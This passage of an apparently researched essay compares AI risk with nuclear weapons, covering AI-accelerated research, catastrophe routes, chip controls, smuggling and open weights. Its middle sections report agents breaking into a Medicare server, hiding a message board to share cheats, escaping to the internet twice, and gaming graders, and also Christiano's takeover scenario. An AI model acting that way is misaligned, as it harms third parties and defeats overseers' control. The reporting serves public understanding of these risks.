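The best outside evidence came later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR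 analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

If the pace really has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

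1. A model's ability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the increase in labour must be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or about four to nine times.
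3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people could supply alone.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that it fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

Such reports can easily be wrong. In March 2026, the median answer in a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers was that AI made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic itself thought somewhat high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt called a true fourfold speed-up of everything researchers do very unlikely. A METR note in July estimated the gain from the amount of code produced. If researchers once spent half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, a standard economic formula gives a gain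 of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Experiments should settle the matter, but many developers refused to join METR's comparison of work with and without AI because they did not want to work without it.

Sceptics have made mistakes too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

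The dispute over how much of the acceleration came from AI bears more directly on whether people are still needed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. When he counts that compute, AI's share falls below half. He still thinks AI made a large difference, but that much of the acceleration depended on people buying chips.

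### A model of AI research without people

These estimates all describe people and AI working together. If AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, better software would make the AI researchers faster or let more of them run at once, but each improvement would also be harder to find than the last. Progress would speed up or slow down depending on which effect was stronger.

The number r measures the balance. It is how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all research done so far). Software quality here means how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute.

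At r = 1.2, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, for software quality to double. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much effort as the one before. But the AI researchers work twice as fast, because their software is twice as good. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or 0.89, times as long as the last, which is about 11 per cent less time.

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.69 times as much effort as the last. Dividing by two gives 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before.

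Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes five months, close to the recent pace Ho and colleagues measured. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Under 2 months | About 2 years 7 months |
| 1 | 5 months | 4 years 2 months |
| 0.7 | About 6 years | About 22 years |

At r = 1.2, the model fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. No real system can do that, so r would have to fall at some point as the software approached the best that the chips allowed. The model is therefore useful for the early doublings but can't reliably predict how the growth would end.

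AI improves without people in every row of the table, but it improves explosively only at r = 1.2. If r is 0.7, AI could stop depending on people and governments could still have decades to respond.

Nobody has a good estimate of r. In a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden treated values from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. That range includes the slow case and a case much faster than any in the table.

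Past data may also give too high a value. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his made-up example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four times as efficient. Some past progress may therefore have depended on ever larger training runs, which would not be possible with a fixed number of chips. Davidson guesses that the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before the size of their runs has changed much. He asks companies to publish data that would test this.

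### Chips and waiting

The simple model assumes that research goes twice as fast when researchers work twice as fast. But researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have improved recent models more than larger training runs have.

The result could change a lot depending on whether experiments or ideas are in short supply. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed, doubling the labour makes research only about 1.46 times as fast. In the feedback model with r = 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.78 ÷ 1.46, or about 1.22, times as long as the last, so progress slows down instead of speeding up. It would speed up only if r were above about 1.8. This is probably too pessimistic, since better software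 also lets many experiments run on less compute.

Some experiments, such as a two-month training run, also take time however clever the researcher is. An AI can run smaller trials in the meantime to guess the result, but some methods behave differently at larger scale, so the guesses will sometimes be wrong.

More chips would relieve both problems, but people still make them. A chip factory takes years to build, and data centres need power stations and grid connections. Anthropic accepts that any of these might limit progress more than a lack of intelligence does. They are also the easiest things for governments to interfere with, for instance through export controls.

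However, these limits may matter little at first. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and companies already own many chips. AI could become far more capable on existing hardware before further progress required a new factory.

### Whether anyone is in charge

Harari and Raskin are right if they mean that AI speeds up AI research led by people. Even the lower estimates suggest this, and warheads have never sped up their designers' work in a comparable way. The evidence does not show that AI can improve itself with nobody in charge. Anthropic says "we are not there yet", and OpenAI's own figures show that people still make the main decisions and often correct the agents.

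People have also shown that they can stop the work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service it used for training, then paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. If AI had been improving itself without people, there might have been nobody able to do this.

But stopping one project does not necessarily slow research much. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of worries about the model's hacking abilities. Within a week, compute for that class of model fell by 59 per cent in the training work OpenAI analysed. People remained in charge, and they moved about 85 per cent of the freed compute to other models.

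The situation may also change soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" a further threshold, which requires progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met this further threshold.

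Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such forecasts assume that the methods that made AI good at writing code will also make it good at judging research. The TASTE results give some reason to doubt this, but AI has overcome similar weaknesses before.

### What outsiders would need to see

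Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. If every leading company published these figures regularly, readers could see whether people's share of the work was shrinking, but not whether the remaining share mattered. A person who approves every decision an AI makes may contribute nothing or may be preventing a disaster.

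A company could test that more directly by randomly assigning a large number of research projects so that people direct half and AI directs the rest, with the same compute. If the AI-directed projects did just as well, the need for people's judgment would no longer be limiting AI research. If they did much worse, AI research would still depend on people, even in a company where AI wrote all the code.

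To measure r, researchers would have to let AI improve AI for several rounds on a fixed set of chips and see whether each round took more or less time than the last. With the most capable models, this would be the process that Kaplan says "we must avoid" unless people oversee it. Researchers could instead use small models on an isolated network, watching throughout and ready to stop the experiment but giving no advice. The result would be informative about small models but might not hold for large ones if Davidson's scale-dependent methods matter more than he expects.

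## Whether AI can cause a catastrophe without a human decision

Harari thinks AI could do harm without a person deciding to, whereas somebody has to order the launch of a warhead. "Atom bombs could not make decisions," he told a London audience in 2023, adding that a person decided to bomb Hiroshima. He called AI the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself, as Taylor reported in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (2023).

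Calling AI the "first" technology to act without a human decision is an exaggeration. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, long after the soldier who laid it has left, and a computer worm infects machines its author doesn't know about. But a landmine can only explode where it lies, while an AI agent can work out its own way of doing a task and try another if that fails, so the person who set the task may not know what the agent will do. We can compare AI with nuclear weapons without settling whether an agent decides the way people do, by asking whether any person chose the harmful step.

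### Three routes to harm

AI could do harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. An accident here means harm that nobody intended and that people can still stop.

| Route | What people intended | Can people stop it? | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The harm | Often, by stopping the attacker | A deliberate attack |
| Accident | Something else | Yes, once they notice | An accidental detonation, or a launch after a false alarm |
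| Loss of control | Something else | No | None |

Loss of control has no nuclear counterpart because a warhead does nothing more after it explodes. People could not stop a nuclear winter either, but it would happen only after they had fought a nuclear war. Misuse of AI can also lead to loss of control, for example if a criminal releases a self-copying agent and nobody can then remove the copies.

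### An accident that nobody wants

In 2019, a contributor to an online forum about AI safety argued that the nuclear comparison misleads people who worry about AI escaping control. On this view, an AI catastrophe would be more like Chernobyl than Hiroshima, because it would mostly be an accident, whereas states build nuclear weapons to do harm or at least threaten it. Rivals have opposing interests over a weapon, but they all want to avoid an accident, so they should find it much easier to cooperate. Mutual assured destruction also has no obvious equivalent for AI.

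The usual reply is that competition makes people accept the risk of an accident, because a developer who takes more care may fall behind. An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Two developers are racing to build superintelligence and are equally likely to win. Each values its own success at 100 and a disaster at 0. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent while they race. If one stands aside, the other could slow down, which would reduce the chance to 5 per cent, or carry on as before. The table gives the expected value to the developer deciding whether to stand aside.

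| | If it values the rival's success at 60 | If it values the rival's success at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 40 | 30 |
| Stand aside, and the rival slows down | 57 | 19 |
| Stand aside, and the rival carries on | 30 | 10 |

Rival developers that want to avoid the same accident may still fail to cooperate. A developer that can tolerate losing should hold back, but only if it trusts its rival to slow down. One that hates losing should race even when the chance of disaster is one in two. A developer that thinks the chance of disaster is only 1 per cent will race in almost any case.

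Much in nuclear history supports this reply. In the 1960s, the US Air Force kept bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy all its bombers on the ground. The bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 was on one of these flights. Another collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain in 1966, and a third crashed in Greenland in 1968. Both later crashes scattered plutonium, and the Air Force ended the flights only after the one in Greenland. Nobody wanted these accidents, but commanders feared a Soviet attack more.

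The superpowers cooperated on some precautions. They set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Neither measure weakened either side's military. Taking missiles off high alert might have done so, and the United States and Russia still keep many of theirs ready to launch. In an AI race, the main precaution is to slow down, which puts anyone who does it alone at a disadvantage.

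Another reason for doubt is that a reactor accident like Chernobyl mostly hurts the country responsible, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, while loss of control over a superintelligence would hurt everyone. The developer who took the risk would therefore suffer only a small part of the harm.

AI companies already knowingly accept some risk. In September 2026, OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI is still competing, but its statement might make a slowdown more likely by giving rivals a little more reason to expect that it would join one.

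### What attackers do with AI

Criminals and states already misuse AI to attack computers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) describes how attackers take software that lets security staff use AI agents to test their own defences, and run it on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run.

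The NCSC also gave reasons for calm. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would lack. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future tools may be quieter. But David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet good enough to rely on. His forecast counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's hope that defenders will gain at least as much as attackers.

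These attacks fall far short of a catastrophe, partly because few attackers want destruction. Criminals seeking a ransom, for example, need victims who can still pay. AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). The greater danger comes from the few who do want destruction. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. An attack on hospitals or the power supply could kill people, though probably far fewer than a single nuclear weapon would kill in a city. But anyone with a computer and a motive can attempt such an attack, whereas only nine governments can order a nuclear one.

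### What OpenAI's agents did unasked

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI systems disobeyed instructions or did things their developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and the company found out months later.

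One of OpenAI's agents broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to run its own instructions on the Medicare site's server and took public and non-public data. This account comes from government documents set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the government did not believe the agent had reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

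A more worrying case began as a test of hacking skills. The Inquirer (2026) reports that a group of models set up a hidden message board, used it through May and June to share ideas for cheating, and eventually reached the internet. Staff noticed the escape and cleaned up the system, but two days later the agents got out again unnoticed. OpenAI shut them down in July, after they had broken into another AI company's network. This came closer to loss of control than the Medicare breach did, because the first attempt to stop the agents failed, but it was still an accident because the second attempt succeeded.

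Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suspects that training taught the agents to behave like this. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the grader misses a successful cheat, it rewards the cheat. In another published case that fits this explanation, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In its written reasoning, the agent raised several times the question of whether this was ethical, but it went ahead, and the AI model grading the task marked some of its answers correct.

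Nobody told these agents to break in anywhere, but people made the break-ins possible when they decided to connect agents to the live internet, run some of them without the usual safeguards and leave the grading to AI. OpenAI has since cut off internet access during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. An AI catastrophe that happened without anyone deciding to do harm would probably also follow from many human decisions.

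The damage in the published cases, such as stolen data, intrusions and a payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, is far smaller than that of a nuclear explosion. The cases are also rare. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of runs, although it may have missed other breaches. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that predates these disclosures, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. None of those agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

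That is reassuring only if somebody is monitoring the AI and can understand what they see. OpenAI's staff missed the message board for weeks. The company also found that substantially less can be learned about possible misbehaviour from the written reasoning of its newer model, Astra, according to Fortune (2026). These cases, like the nuclear false alarm of 1983, show that something can go badly wrong and that people have so far stopped it in time.

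### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano expects that people may soon be unable to stop AI. He helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen fighting the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "an AI accident" is the most likely cause of death for most of the people in the room.

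A week later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He was speaking for himself and not for the board. He gave three main reasons:

- **Speed.** He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He cites the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and METR's work on the pace of progress.
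- **Training.** Developers reward models for high scores, which is not the same as teaching them to help people, as Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano thinks no current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes that AI systems will find a better one while they are improving themselves.
- **Security.** He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company slowed down for safety, a rival state could steal its work and race ahead.

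He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The takeover he imagines resembles the July break-in, but on a much larger scale. As Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of agents inside a company takes control of it, spreads billions of copies of itself across the internet and then overthrows the American government.

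Christiano admits that few people share his view on stopping the work, and there are good reasons to be sceptical of his figures. They are judgements that nobody can check as physicists check a calculation. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a 10 per cent risk of takeover and a one in three chance of superintelligence imply that superintelligence would take over roughly three times in ten, within the year. The true rate depends on how such a system would behave and how well people would resist it, and nobody has experience of either. The timing is also doubtful, since people still direct AI research and nobody has a good estimate of how fast it would go without them.

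The incidents are weaker evidence than Christiano suggests. He says the field has seen roughly what he would expect shortly before something really bad. But careless grading during training would produce agents that cheat whether or not a takeover was possible, so their cheating does little to show whether the world is in great danger or just has badly trained software. The agents in the published cases were mostly overdoing a task that somebody had given them. Christiano could reply that this is not reassuring, because an agent need not seek power for its own sake. The Medicare agent broke into a server because that helped it research medical spending, and a far more capable agent might find that controlling many servers helped it more.

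Even if Christiano's figure is ten times too high, the risk would still be 1 per cent in a year, more than 3,000 times the three-in-a-million chance that Joy gives for the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere. A sceptic who dismisses the warning altogether needs some reason to think that people will keep stopping agents much more capable than the ones that escaped twice from OpenAI.

### One person decides, then many others act

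Christiano wants the companies to stop, and at present a handful of executives could make that choice. Gibbons compares their position with that of the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, according to polls, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

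If officers carry out the president's order correctly, the missiles hit the targets the president chose. After an executive releases a model, however, every user makes new decisions that the executive neither knows about nor controls. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. Requiring a second person's consent could prevent a reckless release but could not govern what users do afterwards, so it would control less of the danger from a model than from a missile.

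OpenAI's cases show that harm can also come before any release. In 2023, Harari advised developers to distinguish developing a technology from deploying it, since nobody has to deploy what they have developed. That is sensible advice against misuse, but the Medicare agent did its damage inside the company's own research programme. The decision that mattered was to run an agent on the live internet without the usual safeguards. Engineers probably make such decisions every day without consulting the head of the company.

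### Deterrence and blame

Threats work only on people who have a choice. They may deter a government or a criminal from misusing AI if investigators can identify who was responsible. They cannot directly deter an accident, but the prospect of punishment may make developers more careful, and mutual assured AI malfunction would threaten their projects before anything went wrong. Threats would be useless once people had lost control of an AI.

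If an attack can happen without a human order, its victim may also misjudge whether anyone ordered it. Suppose a Chinese company's agent broke into an American military network, much as OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare site. The US government would have to guess whether the Chinese government had ordered the intrusion. OpenAI took almost two months to find out what its own agent had done, so the Chinese government might truthfully say it knew nothing. But it could say the same if it had ordered the attack. In the false alarms of the Cold War, officers had to establish whether missiles were really coming. Here the intrusion would be real, and radar and satellites could not show whether it was intended. Governments could agree to hold each state responsible for whatever its companies' agents do. A state could then no longer avoid punishment by claiming ignorance, but governments would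 also be committed to punishing genuine accidents.

Blame for a nuclear attack would fall on whoever gave the order, but nobody ordered the Medicare breach, so blame for it is also harder to assign. Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The company emailed the Australian agency 83 days after the event, and the agency's staff did not see the message for another day and a half. The agency had also left a flaw in its server. OpenAI did not decide to attack, but it seems to deserve most of the blame because of how it ran its tests and how late it told Australia.

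Fear of blame does little to restrain people who risk everyone's lives, because nobody would survive to blame them. Before the first atomic test, the mathematician Richard Hamming checked the arithmetic in a calculation of whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The arithmetic was right, but he could not vouch for the physics, because nobody had been able to experiment at such energies. When he told a friend how much this troubled him, the friend replied that "no one will ever blame you".

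For risks of that size, the law has to apply before the harm occurs, so governments must at least hear about the smaller accidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover OpenAI's cases. OpenAI published them voluntarily. In Australia, the Medicare breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

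## Whether AI can be kept as scarce as nuclear weapons

An AI that never copies itself can still spread, because people can sell, steal, publish or imitate it. Nuclear weapons have only ever spread through people, and after eighty years nine states have them, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Governments could hope to limit the spread of AI as successfully if it also depends on something they can keep from others. This property is called excludability, the degree to which an owner can prevent others from obtaining something.

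### If the bomb had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to release nuclear energy, such as passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Anyone with a grudge could then have built a bomb in a garage and destroyed a city. Export controls would have been useless because nobody can restrict glass, metal and electricity. Inspectors would have had to watch every home. Bostrom concluded, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard" (quoted in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen, 2023).

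Nielsen adds a calculation that makes the luck look greater. At five cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, a kiloton of energy costs about $50,000, so the energy released over Hiroshima was worth roughly $750,000. But the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Most of that paid for fissile material, and the American weapons designer Ted Taylor thought that anyone who already had plutonium could make a crude bomb with high explosives and a few things from a hardware store.

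The nuclear record therefore covers the control of something hard to make, and it gives little guidance about anything easy to make. But difficulty does not explain all of it. About two dozen countries could build a bomb and have decided not to because of treaties, alliances and their own judgement. Difficulty explains why only countries have had to make that decision, and why nobody has had to persuade a company, sect or criminal gang not to build a nuclear arsenal.

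### Fissile material, chips and weights

Governments might try to keep two ingredients of AI scarce: the chips that train and run a model, and the weights of the finished model. Each differs from fissile material in its own way.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few plants make it, and governments own or watch most of them | Very few companies can make them, but millions are already in use | None once somebody publishes them |
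| Detectability | Instruments can find tiny traces | One is easy to hide, but thousands together need a large building and a lot of power | A copy looks like any other large file |
| Cost of one more | Long work in a very expensive plant | About $30,000 for an H100 in 2025 | Almost nothing |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a bomb | No, though a chip does one job at a time and is out of date within years | No, and any number of people can use copies at once |
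| What a small leak gives away | Nothing below the amount for a bomb, then a whole bomb | Very little, since training a leading model takes thousands | The entire model |

A thief who steals enough plutonium for one bomb can use it only once, to destroy one city. Smuggled chips can train one model and later train a better one. But controls on chips can tolerate many small thefts, unlike controls on plutonium. Model weights combine the worst features of both, because a single theft is enough and the thief can keep using them.

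### The case for controlling chips

Sastry and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for controlling chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other inputs to AI, for four reasons. Large collections of chips are detectable. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them. Officials can count them and measure how powerful they are. Finally, the supply chain is extremely concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI.

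Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that controls on compute have limits. Better algorithms and chips steadily make a given ability cheaper to achieve, so a fixed limit on compute restricts less each year. Some dangerous models, such as specialised biology models, may never need much compute. The controls can also invade privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power in whoever runs them, and Sastry and colleagues advise leaving small-scale computing alone. They claim that controlling chips is the best available way to control AI, which is a weaker claim than saying that it works as well as controlling uranium does for nuclear weapons.

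The June 2025 essay in AI Frontiers denies even a rough equivalence. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. The essay argues that a few firms' control of the chip supply is temporary, because China has strong economic reasons to catch up and export controls add to them. Controls only delay rivals, so what matters is how the country imposing them uses that time. If slightly older open-weight models are good enough for most businesses, armies and criminals, a country will not need the best chips.

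Experience supports part of this. American controls in the 1990s restricted computers above a set performance limit, and buyers got round them by combining chips that fell below it, according to CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a competitive model despite its shortage of chips by using cleverer memory management and artificial training data.

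The prediction that the supply will soon stop being concentrated has been less accurate. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Epoch AI thinks the share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. The restrictions on chipmaking machines probably explain much of the gap. Another AI Frontiers article, *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, argues that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have received at least one of ASML's most advanced machines in 2019 if nobody had blocked the sale, and would then probably have bought many more.

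Controls on chipmaking machines also resemble nuclear controls more closely than controls on chips do. Khan's customers wanted centrifuges because a country with centrifuges can keep enriching uranium. Likewise, a country that smuggled in a chip factory could keep making chips instead of having to smuggle in each one. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* made an early comparison of controls on software, data, chips and chipmaking equipment, and judged the equipment the most effective place to intervene.

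### Missing chips

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

The amounts are large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power in the country. The researchers reached this figure by two routes:

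- **Chips leaving legal channels.** They added up every alleged diversion in indictments and press reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The median result was 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** They multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips that each seemed to sell. The median was 700,000.

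The two agree, which is encouraging, but they don't confirm each other independently because some of the same cases appear in both. The estimate also depends heavily on a guess that anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of smuggling is discovered, and its full range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records also suggest smuggling, however. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

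The alleged smugglers range from a college student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth. The most disputed case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspections of its sites accounted for only about 86,000. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports Huang's testimony that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Huang also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and nobody has proved in court that it was.

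A rough calculation suggests that such leaks could supply enough chips to train a leading model. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. If a leading model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, 30,000 chips could train it in a little over three months. That number of chips is less than a twentieth of Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers delivered, though somebody would have to gather them in one place and know how to use them. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, training a model of the same ability in the same time would take about 5,000 chips a year later and about 140 after three years. The plutonium in a bomb cannot be reduced like that, because the chain reaction dies out in too small a lump, and nobody has found a comparable minimum for AI.

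Still, the controls have had an effect. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies legally owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips add roughly 3 per cent, so China, the world's second AI power, had less than a tenth of the hardware. Nuclear controls would not count as a success if smugglers had supplied a third of a country's plutonium, because plutonium can give aasState without nuclear weapons the means to build them. Adding half as many chips again makes a country stronger but doesn't change its status in that way.

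People can also use a chip without possessing it. A Chinese company could rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model over the internet, which was generally legal until recently. Senator Tim Scott complained about this at the hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Two weeks earlier, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had issued a rule restricting it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for sending advanced chips to any data centre that will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Enforcing the rule means finding out who a data centre's customers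 are and who owns them, which is harder than finding a physical shipment. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang described new software that helps to locate Nvidia's chips, but he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

### The second bomb and the second copy

The need for chips limits who can train a leading model much more than it limits who can run one that has already been published. On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1,100 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them can hold the model with some room to spare. The table compares a group that wants to run Ergo with the Soviet Union after 1945, which had the best help any state has had in copying a bomb.

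| | Soviet Union, 1945 to 1949 | A group that wants to run Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| What the first maker's work gave it | Fuchs's description of the bomb | The finished model |
| What it still needed | Uranium, a reactor, a plant to separate plutonium, and a bomb to assemble | Sixteen H100s, for about $500,000, or under $800 a day if each rents for $2 an hour |
| People | A new industry | A few engineers |
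| Time | Four years | Two and a half hours to download over a fast connection, then some setting up |
| A further one | More plutonium | The same file on more chips |

Sixteen H100s is also the most anyone could keep outside a monitored site under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. That limit would stop a group from training a dangerous model, but not from running one as large as Ergo.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, since the Soviet Union was making a weapon and the group is only using one. No state is known to have sold or given away a finished warhead, so every new nuclear power had to build its own. A developer that wants to match the best AI model also has to build its own, which takes thousands of chips and skilled staff. But AI can spread by copying too, and publishing a model's weights lets people use the model without having to build one.

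### A lead of two months, or ten

How long a new ability remains scarce depends on how soon somebody publishes a model that has it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay for several major releases. For each model, he counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score on a broad index of tests and the model's weights becoming public. The delay was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 days for Ergo. It was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026.

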